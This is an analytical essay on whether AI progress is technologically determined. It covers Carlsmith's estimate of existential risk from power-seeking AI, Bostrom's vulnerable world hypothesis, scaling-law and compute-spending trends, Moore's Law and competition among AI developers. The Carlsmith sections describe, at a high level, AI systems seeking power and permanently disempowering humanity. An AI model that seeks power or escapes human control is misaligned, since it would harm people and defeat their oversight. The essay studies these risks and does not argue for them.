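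The fifth premise is a shaping claim, since it is about what a technology would do to the distribution of power. Carlsmith's credence in it is 40%, so he thinks it more likely than not that humanity would avoid losing power for good, even after power-seeking systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage. People might respond by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing on international bans. These responses might also fail, particularly if capabilities were growing very fast or if safe systems cost so much more that cautious actors fell behind. Some researchers also describe a slower route, in which people lose influence gradually without any AI seizing power.

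Bostrom's 2019 paper contains a broader shaping claim. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck, and people cannot put balls back.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

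- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

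Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His main illustration is a world in which Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had needed only household materials, a tiny fraction of people would have destroyed cities, and governments could have done little to prevent it.

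Thinking this through makes it hard to deny that technology shapes society to some degree. The two worlds differ in a fact of physics that no social group chose, and the politics of the second would be unrecognisable. But the word "unless" in the hypothesis matters just as much, because the same invention could be survivable in a society with different institutions. The hypothesis is therefore a soft shaping claim, in which the danger of an invention depends partly on the society that develops it.

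The urn is more questionable as a picture of where technologies come from. The balls are already inside, with fixed properties, before anybody reaches in, whereas bicycle makers changed their designs in response to complaints. Bostrom accepts that the picture is limited and suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, a tube-shaped urn in which some come out before others (much like Heilbroner's sequence), and a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once.

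He therefore considers it unrealistic to halt all technological development, and thinks that doing so would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He says this is compatible with "plausible forms of technological determinism", because people could still affect the order and timing of technologies even if they were bound to develop every possible one. He uses the same point against scientists who say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't. If their work made no difference to when the discovery happened, he argues, it would be a waste of time and they should stop for that reason.

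But delay can't protect people indefinitely from a danger that has no defence, so Bostrom looks to policing and global governance. He imagines everybody wearing a necklace of cameras and microphones, which would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He doesn't say this would be desirable overall. The autonomy claim matters here because the less confident one is that societies can permanently refuse a particular technology, the stronger the case for watching everyone who might use it.

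### What the numbers do

Multiplying Carlsmith's six credences gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He also warned against taking the figure too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed.

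With the other five premises held fixed, the total is about 0.064 × q, where q is the probability of the incentive premise. Lowering q from 80% to 40% reduces the total to 2.6%, and lowering it to 20% reduces the total to 1.3%. Raising it to 100% gives only 6.4%. Someone certain of the first two premises, that the systems will be feasible and that the incentives will be strong, would still arrive at only 9.9%. Most of the doubt in Carlsmith's estimate is about safety and how people would respond to failures.

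The calculation probably understates the effect of weaker incentives, because developers with little to gain would also be less tempted to deploy something unsafe. Carlsmith allows for this connection between the premises in a shorter version of the argument that omits the incentive premise, where he lowers the credence about safety from 40% to 35%. But the true risk would not fall to zero along with q, since somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity.

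A reader who expects governments to ban deployment should lower the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise, not his incentive premise. The incentive premise is mostly about whether planning is useful, and a ban doesn't make planning less useful. If an effective ban would cut the fourth premise from 65% to 20%, the total probability of catastrophe would fall to 1.6%.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this way of dividing up the argument pushes estimates too low. It argues that the report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The difference matters most over long periods, since a risk of 0.5% a year compounds to 39% over a century and 92% over five centuries. A person can therefore get from a small yearly risk to near certainty without believing that technology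 is autonomous, but they have to assume that the yearly risk will stay the same for five hundred years and that people will do nothing to reduce it.

### Does the case need inevitability?

The usual reply to the charge of determinism is that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies precaution. Carlsmith says his main point is that the risk is "disturbingly substantive", rather than the specific numbers. Similarly, if an inspector told a ferry company that a ship's hull had a 1% chance of failing on the next crossing, the company ought to keep the ship in port, and the inspector could give that warning without believing that the failure was inevitable.

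I think this reply rebuts the charge of hard determinism. Someone who gives a 35% chance that the technology won't be feasible in time, and a 60% chance that people would contain a trillion-dollar failure, doesn't think only one future is possible.

This reply works less well against the more modest criticism that forecasters assume developers will go ahead. A low total probability doesn't remove that assumption, because one of the numbers used to calculate the total already includes it. The reply also doesn't help much if the total is unreliable, since somebody can assign 1% to almost any disaster. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, saying that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he has a background sense that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong.

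The reply also doesn't show how best to reduce the risk. Halving the probability of the third premise through safety research would reduce the total from 5.1% to 2.6%, and so would halving that of the fourth by keeping dangerous systems out of use. Anyone who regards deployment as settled will consider only the research. Choosing between the two requires knowing how hard it is to change what developers do, which Carlsmith's percentages don't measure.

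## Do AI scaling trends run by themselves?

AI scaling trends continue only because people keep paying for them. Since 2020, developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs about fivefold every year, and according to the latest figures, roughly three quarters of that growth came from bigger budgets. Carlsmith's 65% estimate for feasibility drew on such trends, so it was partly a forecast about budgets. But a trend that depends on people can still be steady enough to predict, and those who expected this one to fade have mostly been wrong so far.

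A chart of AI progress combines a fitted relation between computation and performance, the growth of inputs such as money and chips, and someone's choice of what to measure. Only the fitted relation looks anything like a law of nature.

### A formula without dates

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, a penalty for predicting text badly. If a model gives probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The test score is the average loss over many tokens. A score of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token.

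As long as the models were large enough and had enough data, loss fell with compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, according to

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.05,

where C₀ is a fitted constant. In other words, loss is proportional to C^(−α). Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 13.5% to 16.8%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The returns are small, but they were remarkably regular, and the relation held while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude.

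Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network hardly affected its performance. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is awkward for anyone hoping to write a history of language models like that of the bicycle, because engineers could have chosen a different shape and got similar results. Performance depended far more on the scale of the model, the data and the compute, which someone has to pay for.

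The formula can't hold forever, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, because performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

If the floor L∞ made up half of a model's loss, ten times the compute would cut that loss by only about 5%. The slope also differs between experimental settings, so the text treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

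Neither version of the formula contains a variable for time, so predicting a date requires an assumption about how fast people will increase C. The date in Carlsmith's feasibility premise also depends on an assumption about people.

### What would remain if spending stopped growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, training compute for the most advanced language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. Since 2023 the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49× a year. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives

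3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2,

which is close to the measured 5. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from their logarithms:

ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) ≈ 0.76.

So spending accounts for about 76% of the growth and better value for money in chips for 24%. The split is rough because the figures cover different periods. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that costs have grown more slowly, by 2.4× a year since 2016. Epoch AI found that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, so the lower cost estimate would put spending's share at about 59%, which is still more than half.

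If developers kept their budgets level, they would still buy chips every year, and the chips would keep improving. The table applies Epoch AI's hardware figure and Kaplan and colleagues' exponent to three cases.

| Training budgets | Growth in compute a year | Time to reach ten times the compute | Fall in loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 3.5× a year, as now | 5.2× | 1.4 years | 7.9% |
| Double every year | 3.0× | 2.1 years | 5.3% |
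| Stay level | 1.49× | 5.8 years | 2.0% |

Level budgets might slow the growth of compute further, because chip makers pay for new designs out of sales to these same customers. Better algorithms, however, get more out of the same compute. Epoch AI explains that researchers use "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares three estimates in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. If that gain continued under level budgets, effective compute would still grow about 4.5× a year, compared with nearly 16× now.

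Algorithmic progress might slow if compute growth slows, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this dependence in a model of the time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If budgets stopped growing, the growth rate of compute would fall to about 24% of its present value. The time horizon, which doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, would then double about every 29 months. The model assumes that AI systems won't accelerate software research by themselves, but some forecasters expect that they will.

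According to another Epoch AI breakdown, each year from 2018 on developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and had chips that were 1.41 times as fast. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute, but developers can't usefully keep extending them, because a rival who starts later gets better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with even more chips.

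Spending was still rising in 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But if the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5× a year and the big companies' capital spending grows 1.8×, training takes a larger share of that spending every year, which can't continue indefinitely unless total spending grows faster.

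### Choosing a measure

A buyer can learn very little from a model's loss about what the model can do, so forecasters usually plot something else. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, plots the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In March, METR corrected its estimates, lowering recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version, which requires success 80% of the time. The trend is steep in all these estimates, but the forecast depends heavily on the choice of years and success rate. Over two years, a doubling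 every 89 days multiplies the horizon by almost 300, while a doubling every 4.2 months multiplies it by about 50.

By May 2026, METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The models were still improving, but METR's chart could no longer reliably show by how much. To extend the chart, somebody has to write longer tasks and find skilled people to time on them.

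Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Scores for non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, so which company is ahead depends on which abilities are measured.

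Measures can also make progress look slower than it is. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected how one model's success rate on a test would rise with spending on training. It estimated that a billion-dollar version would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. The projection may have been sound for one way of using a model, but users had already beaten both figures by applying existing models in more inventive ways.

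Two organisations using different tests both find rapid improvement, so the trend is unlikely to come only from selective plotting. The choice of measure matters more for the exact rate of improvement, and forecasters need that rate to estimate a date.

### Moore's Law

STS scholars faced a smooth exponential curve long before AI scaling. Moore's Law, the rule that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two, troubled historians of technology, and Paul Ceruzzi (2005) raised the problem in the field's own journal in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*. A later post, the IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, appears to be his as well. It calls the law "unnerving" for historians because the upheavals of the 1960s and the decades since had not visibly changed the curve. Its author had once suggested that the emperor of social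 construction might have no clothes, but he says in the post that he was being provocative and doesn't believe it.

Ethan Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, argues that the curve did change and that people revised the law to match. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Journalists often wrote eighteen months, and Mollick's own fit for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s gives 26 months. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies the count by about a million, compared with about 600 for doubling every 26 months.

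Moore also left chips from 1965 to 1968 out of his 1975 graph, because none came close to the complexity that manufacturers could have reached. That made sense for his purpose, which was to plot the limit of economical production. But in 1977 his partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* as if it showed chips in general. Mollick thinks these articles did much to establish the popular belief in an unbroken law.

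MacKenzie had earlier suggested that such trends are self-fulfilling prophecies, and his clearest example comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he therefore decided it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect a fourfold gain from better components, and he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors in parallel. The expected rate also discouraged designers from aiming higher, because that meant more risk and a machine few customers could afford.

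In chip making, a shared forecast also helped firms coordinate. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that making chips takes many interdependent steps, with tools and materials from different firms. A firm that improves its own step gains little unless the others are ready at the same time. The industry wrote Moore's Law into a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, so that everybody knew what to aim for. Mody says even chief executives felt locked in, because they believed their partners and competitors were. He contrasts this with the writer Kevin Kelly's view that the law is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps little to slow it down.

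The timing of events counts against a purely social explanation. Moore's first forecast, of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, proved accurate, yet he told an interviewer that he didn't think anybody had been planning a business around his predictions at that point, so the forecast can hardly have been self-fulfilling. Mollick traces the early growth to production costs. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper until defects spoiled too many chips, and better manufacturing kept raising the number that would fit before this happened. A self-fulfilling prophecy better explains the even pace after the late 1970s, when firms did build schedules around Moore's predictions. By then, as Moore recalled in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Mollick adds foreign competition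 and the industry's concentration on a few standard products as further causes.

Physics also set limits. Around 2004, Intel and its rival AMD hit a "thermal wall" because their processors produced too much heat, so they turned to chips with several cores. The University of Minnesota's *Prof. Tom Misa at the Wilson Lecture Series* attributes the earlier success to industry roadmaps, changes in US federal policy and enthusiasm for globalisation. The firms still had a roadmap in 2004, but it couldn't solve the heat problem. Misa (2019) describes his own approach as a middle ground between social construction and determinism, and explaining Moore's Law seems to require such an approach.

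Unlike Kaplan and colleagues' formula, Moore's Law describes change over time. Its nearest AI equivalent is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. That growth is a younger trend and depends more heavily on rising budgets, so the long life of Moore's Law is weak evidence that it will last.

### Forecasts that change the future

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology attract the money, staff and political support it needs. A description or forecast is performative if it helps to bring about what it describes. A forecast can be performative even if determinism is false. Technology and Society quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

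Forecasts and budgets have long been linked. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published on The Technium, Kelly recounts that the US Air Force plotted the progress of aircraft in the early 1950s to decide which future planes to fund. Kaplan and colleagues' paper could serve a similar purpose. Besides measuring loss, they worked out how a laboratory should divide a fixed amount of compute, and recommended training very large models on relatively little data and stopping early. They also expected larger models to perform better than current ones. The paper thus gave readers with money a reason to build a larger model and instructions for doing so.

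If investors believe such a forecast, they can increase C, but their belief can't change the slope at which loss falls. MacKenzie allows for this when he says that many technological predictions prove false and that the material world helps determine which patterns last.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a much stronger argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype is about something expected soon, and it fades when the product disappoints. He uses "deep hype" for promises that civilisation itself will change at some vague later date, which nobody can check now. AGI has no agreed definition, and its supporters are uncertain about when it will come, what it will be worth and how dangerous it will be. He argues that this uncertainty helps them, because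 each investor can imagine a different pay-off. Stories about AGI, which he calls "sociotechnical fictions", draw on the authority of science to make the imagined machine seem worth funding, and the funding then makes the stories more believable.

This plausibly explains how a company could raise billions for something that doesn't exist yet. But the evidence consists of statements and documents from people who promote AGI. It shows what they promised, but not how many investors invested because of the promise rather than because of products already on sale. MacKenzie's interview with the ETA10's designer is better evidence of performativity, because the designer described how he used the expected rate in his calculation.

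The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, does not fit the definition of deep hype very well, because it gives dates that readers can check. *AI 2027* predicts that AI systems will repeatedly improve themselves until they reach superintelligence within a few years. Henry Josephson writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that a key question is whether the important improvements in algorithms carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, automated researchers could find them in small experiments, and progress could accelerate without many more chips. If the best ideas only show their benefits in very large runs, the supply of compute will limit progress.

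This scenario comes closest of those discussed here to a trend that runs by itself, because AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems. Somebody would still own the computers and allow the work to continue, but the yearly decision to increase the budget, which drives most of the growth in compute today, would matter much less.

The scenario might also affect its own chances of coming true. Fisher and Severini warn that people who think AGI is inevitable have a strong motive to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. But a minister who reads *AI 2027* might instead decide to restrict automated research, which would make the scenario less likely. Which effect is larger can't be determined from the text alone, because it depends on who reads it and what they can do about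 it.

### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the two sides in the debate over AI's future, transformationalists and sceptics, disagree more about history and technological change than about the technology. The two sides give different answers to three questions: whether a machine could be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead people can predict technology, and whether innovations will keep outpacing bottlenecks. Some sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that long-range forecasts are worth making. Others make them but fit a different curve.

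The long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how little a curve can settle. Modis thinks that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard version is

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is the moment of fastest growth. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies level off, but thinks that each gives way to another with a steeper curve, so that the overall growth stays exponential. Well before t₀ the formula is almost identical to K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is plain exponential growth. The data from that stage can't reveal the ceiling, because a high K with a late t₀ fits them as well as a low K with an early one.

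In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, and Fisher and Severini don't treat the error as a scandal. But the error is instructive because internet use was an ideal case for the method. A share of the population can't exceed 100%, so growth had to slow eventually. Modis predicted the right shape but put the ceiling 20 points too low. Those who say that AI progress must follow an S-curve may also be right, but they can't tell from that alone whether it will level off next year or in thirty years.

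Belief in exponential growth has also led to an embarrassing prediction. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams took the doubling of coal extraction, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini also cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity may halve about every thirteen years. Progress can still be steady if somebody keeps increasing the effort, though sceptics take the finding as a reason to expect a slowdown. AI scaling has also depended on increasing effort, since each further cut in loss costs more than the last and developers have so far been willing to pay for it.

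Their thesis is convincing for forecasts that span fifty years or the whole of human history, but less so for forecasts of two or three years, where measurements of chips, budgets and test scores can settle many questions. Some of the sceptical arguments they describe are also plainly technical. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that models which learn from human behaviour will not do better than humans or reveal much that humans don't already know. People can check this prediction about training without a theory of history.

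### The record since 2024

Early results don't favour Acemoglu's prediction. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged help from AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may overstate or understate AI's help, and mathematics is a field where computers can check answers. Still, authors would not often give AI such credit if models only repeated what people already knew. Acemoglu's doubts about the wider economy are a separate matter. That forecast covers only ten years, most of which are still to come.

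Doubts about scaling have not held up either. CSET saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for larger models, but Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026 still shows training compute growing fivefold a year. Even people who extrapolated from past trends predicted too little progress. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's figures from 2024 onwards show it doubling much faster. Part of the reason was the arrival of reasoning models, a change of method that no scaling curve from 2020 had included.

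Some forecasts of a slowdown could still prove correct. Epoch AI itself expected compute scaling to slow, because investors would want to see returns before paying for the next step, and because each tenfold increase would add about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the product. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The fivefold figure for training compute is an average since 2020, so a slowdown in the past year would barely change it. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, puts the recent growth of the largest training systems at about 3.55× a year and forecasts a slowdown only after 2028.

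This record should make people more confident in short-range extrapolation, and it counts against the view that the trend was mostly hype. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that the trend runs by itself, because the sceptics' forecasts would also have failed if investors had reliably chosen to pay for the next step each year, which is what happened. People can make choices predictably, as shopkeepers do when they close on Christmas Day.

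Separating the two explanations would require a case where budgets stopped growing while further technical progress remained possible, as when airlines stopped paying for more accurate navigation. If AI progress continued at its old rate through several years of flat budgets, that would strongly support the autonomy claim. If the doubling time lengthened towards 29 months, it would be clear that budgets had been determining the rate of progress.

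## Does competition take away the choice?

Competition narrows the choice, especially when losing means ruin and nobody can enforce rules on everyone. AI developers set their training budgets every year, but an executive who expects rivals to spend more may think the only sensible choice is to spend more too. The trend would then look autonomous from outside, even though people had decided every step.

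Dafoe's 2015 article on determinism builds on this idea with a theory he called military-economic adaptationism, which holds that competition pushes societies onto set paths. Heilbroner had argued that inventions follow a sequence, and Dafoe added a mechanism for determinism that doesn't require machines to have a will of their own.

### How selection could produce a fixed path

The mechanism resembles natural selection and needs three conditions. Groups must compete, in war or trade, so severely that weak ones shrink, disappear or fall under another group's control. They must differ in how they combine technology and organisation, and the differences must affect who wins. A winning combination must last, or other groups must keep copying it, long enough for it to spread. Methods of organisation spread along with machines. A cannon is little use to a king who can't pay for powder or train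 a crew, so taxes and drill tend to spread with it.

If the conditions hold, combinations that bring power spread faster than the rest, whether or not anybody likes them. The societies that remain come to look as if someone had designed them for competition. Dafoe also expects historical trends, such as one towards more destructive weapons, but only while the competition lasts.

Selection by elimination is slow, but people can also anticipate what competition would punish and change course beforehand, which Dafoe calls vicarious selection. For example, a king who has watched artillery knock down his neighbour's walls can buy artillery before he loses a war himself. Vicarious selection can work within a few years, but unlike elimination, it depends on people judging the threat correctly.

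Dafoe used the theory to reconcile determinism and constructivism. The historian Thomas Misa had noticed that scholars who study technology in one firm or town tend to find people making choices, while those who survey whole economies or centuries tend to find machines driving history. Dafoe argued that both can be right, because whether each kind of claim holds depends partly on the scale of analysis.

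Suppose that one way of organising a society lets it grow 1% a year faster than its neighbours. After ten years it is only about 10% ahead, and a historian of that decade will mostly see disputes, personalities and luck. After five hundred years it is about 145 times as large as they are (1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145), and a historian of the whole period will see a trend that no individual could have stopped. The social construction of technology (SCOT) describes events within the decade well. Dafoe places constructivist theories within a broader "selectionism", as special cases where social groups, rather than armies or markets, do the selecting.

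But the 1% wouldn't matter without serious rivals, even over five hundred years, so the theory depends heavily on its first condition.

### Britain's power stations and Japan's guns

One of Dafoe's cases comes from Hughes's history of electric power. Before 1914, London had dozens of small electricity suppliers, which together used ten different frequencies. Local authorities guarded their own systems, and Parliament let them. Berlin and Chicago had the same technology but different politics, and their systems were much more unified. This part of the history fits Pinch and Bijker's social constructivism.

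Then the First World War created urgent demand for munitions. Factories needed more power to make them, so the government pressed neighbouring suppliers to connect their networks. In Dafoe's view, military competition overrode local preferences that peacetime politics had protected for decades.

Later events support the word "conditional". Change slowed as the wartime pressure eased. In 1919 Parliament passed an electricity act without the compulsory powers that reformers wanted, and Britain didn't begin building a national grid until after another act in 1926. But it did build the grid in peacetime. A defender of the theory could say that Britain was by then competing economically with better-electrified countries. That is plausible, but a theory that can attribute the wartime change to war and the peacetime change to trade is hard to disprove.

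The Japanese case covers a much longer period. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for rival warlords. The Tokugawa family unified the country in the early 1600s and then restricted gunmaking and most foreign contact. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the episode famous as proof that a society can give up a technology. Other historians think he exaggerated, since lords kept guns in their armouries and farmers used them against animals. Even so, Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries, while European ones changed a great deal.

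Dafoe's explanation is that the first condition no longer held. The Tokugawa had no equal at home, and the sea kept foreigners at a distance. The condition returned in 1853, when American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered the bay below the capital. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, a new government introduced conscription and built railways and arsenals, and in 1876 it forbade most samurai to wear their swords in public. This is a clear example of vicarious selection, because Japan's leaders had seen what British guns did to China and acted before anyone conquered them.

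Still, the same pressure didn't produce the same response everywhere. Korea's rulers also faced foreign warships but reformed more slowly, and they lost their country to Japan in 1910. The theory is consistent with this because it is about which arrangements survive across a whole population of societies, but that also makes it a poor guide to what any one government will do next.

### Testing the theory on weapons

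Theorists who choose only two cases will usually choose ones that fit their theory. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a much larger sample of 373 societies in 35 regions, covering almost 10,000 years up to the Industrial Revolution. The study recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, and tested which conditions in one century predicted a society's level of military technology in the next.

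Military technology advanced faster when the world's population was larger, in regions nearer to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and where iron and cavalry had arrived. These three factors and farm yields together explained 72% of the variation, although the effect of farm yields did not hold up in every check. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made no consistent difference. Turchin and colleagues conclude that military technology was almost entirely exogenous, meaning that the features of individual states did little to determine it.

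This seems to support the autonomy claim on the largest scale, since a bigger or better-run state didn't get a different history of weapons. But none of the predictors measures competition. People near the Silk Routes met merchants as well as invaders, and a smith can copy a better sword out of curiosity. The study also found no separate effect of being near well-armed regions, which is some evidence against a theory that societies arm out of fear of their neighbours, though the Silk Route measure and the hundred-year steps may have hidden such an effect. Turchin and colleagues caution that their predictors may only correlate with the true causes. They also leave open how often latecomers adopted weapons and how often better-armed societies took over the latecomers. Under Dafoe's theory, both would count as selection, but adopting weapons out of peaceful curiosity would not.

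Historians of war have objected to determinism on other grounds. Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, calls it a "red herring" and prefers the medievalist Lynn White's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through. White's example was the stirrup, which let an armoured rider lean into his lance. Many societies had access to it, but in his account it helped bring about feudalism only where the other necessary conditions were present. Roland adds that people also have to open the door, and that those who want to go through may pay others to open it.

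He uses chariots to show how determinism disappears. Chariots dominated war in the Near East for most of the second millennium BCE, and the Egyptians and Hittites brought an estimated 5,000 to Kadesh in 1275 BCE. Within about a century, chariots had lost their dominance. Historians are unsure why, but possible causes include iron weapons, new infantry tactics, and the cost of the chariot arms race.

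But Roland also writes that from Egypt to Mesopotamia, states either adopted chariots or "ceased to compete in interstate war". This is almost exactly Dafoe's mechanism. A ruler could refuse to adopt chariots, but his state would then drop out of the competition. Roland also grants that people may end up in situations they wouldn't have chosen and that don't serve their interests, and he blames the political and economic forces around the technology. Dafoe could agree with all of this, because in his theory the pressure comes from rivals. They disagree over how much the choice is worth. If a state that refuses a technology loses its independence, Roland is still right to call the technology a "possibility, not an imperative", but the choice is worth little.

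Samuel Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, raises an objection that is harder to answer, though he was writing about Darwinian social science in general, not Dafoe in particular. He argues that even if every social practice were an adaptation, knowing this would rarely help. A biologist studying an animal can look for a few constant pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators. A social practice can spread because it wins wars, makes money, raises birth rates, confers prestige or is simply common already, and these pressures often conflict. Social scientists can seldom run the experiments that would separate them. They have usually thought of the competing hypotheses already, but struggle to choose between them.

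Dafoe concedes part of this, warning that adaptationist explanations can turn into just-so stories, in which somebody looks at whatever survived and invents a reason why it had to. The explanation of the peacetime British grid comes close to being one. Restricting the theory to military and economic power helps because it limits explanations to two named pressures. A further remedy, which Hughes's concept of momentum also needs, is to measure the pressure before predicting the outcome.

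On weapons, though, Bagg's view is close to Dafoe's. He thinks there was "something inevitable" about the spread of advanced weaponry and hierarchical states. Europeans didn't have to be the ones who colonised the world, and a society could choose not to use such weapons, but as long as the weapons won wars, someone would eventually have used them. He concludes that persuading individual groups to give up a harmful practice won't end it if others gain by continuing, but that people can end it by changing the conditions that make it advantageous.

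### AI developers and great powers in 2026

Dafoe claimed that his theory holds only under severe competition and is weakest in a well-regulated economy. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely on price, but none can undercut the others by skipping engine checks, because the regulator would ground its aircraft. Regulation keeps this competition from selecting for unsafe planes.

AI developers compete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which the first developer to reach a key capability captures most of the rewards, so a company that cuts its safety testing puts pressure on the others to do the same. In September 2026, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were almost level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Customers can easily switch suppliers, and investors notice who is ahead.

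It is less clear that a developer who falls behind faces ruin. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it still had the top model on that index. This is weak evidence, because a company that held back for a year while its rivals carried on might not recover. Governments could also set the same rules for all the companies they oversee, but the United States has mostly not done so. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that President Trump and the heads of six companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. So competition among American developers is severe partly because their government has done little to limit it.

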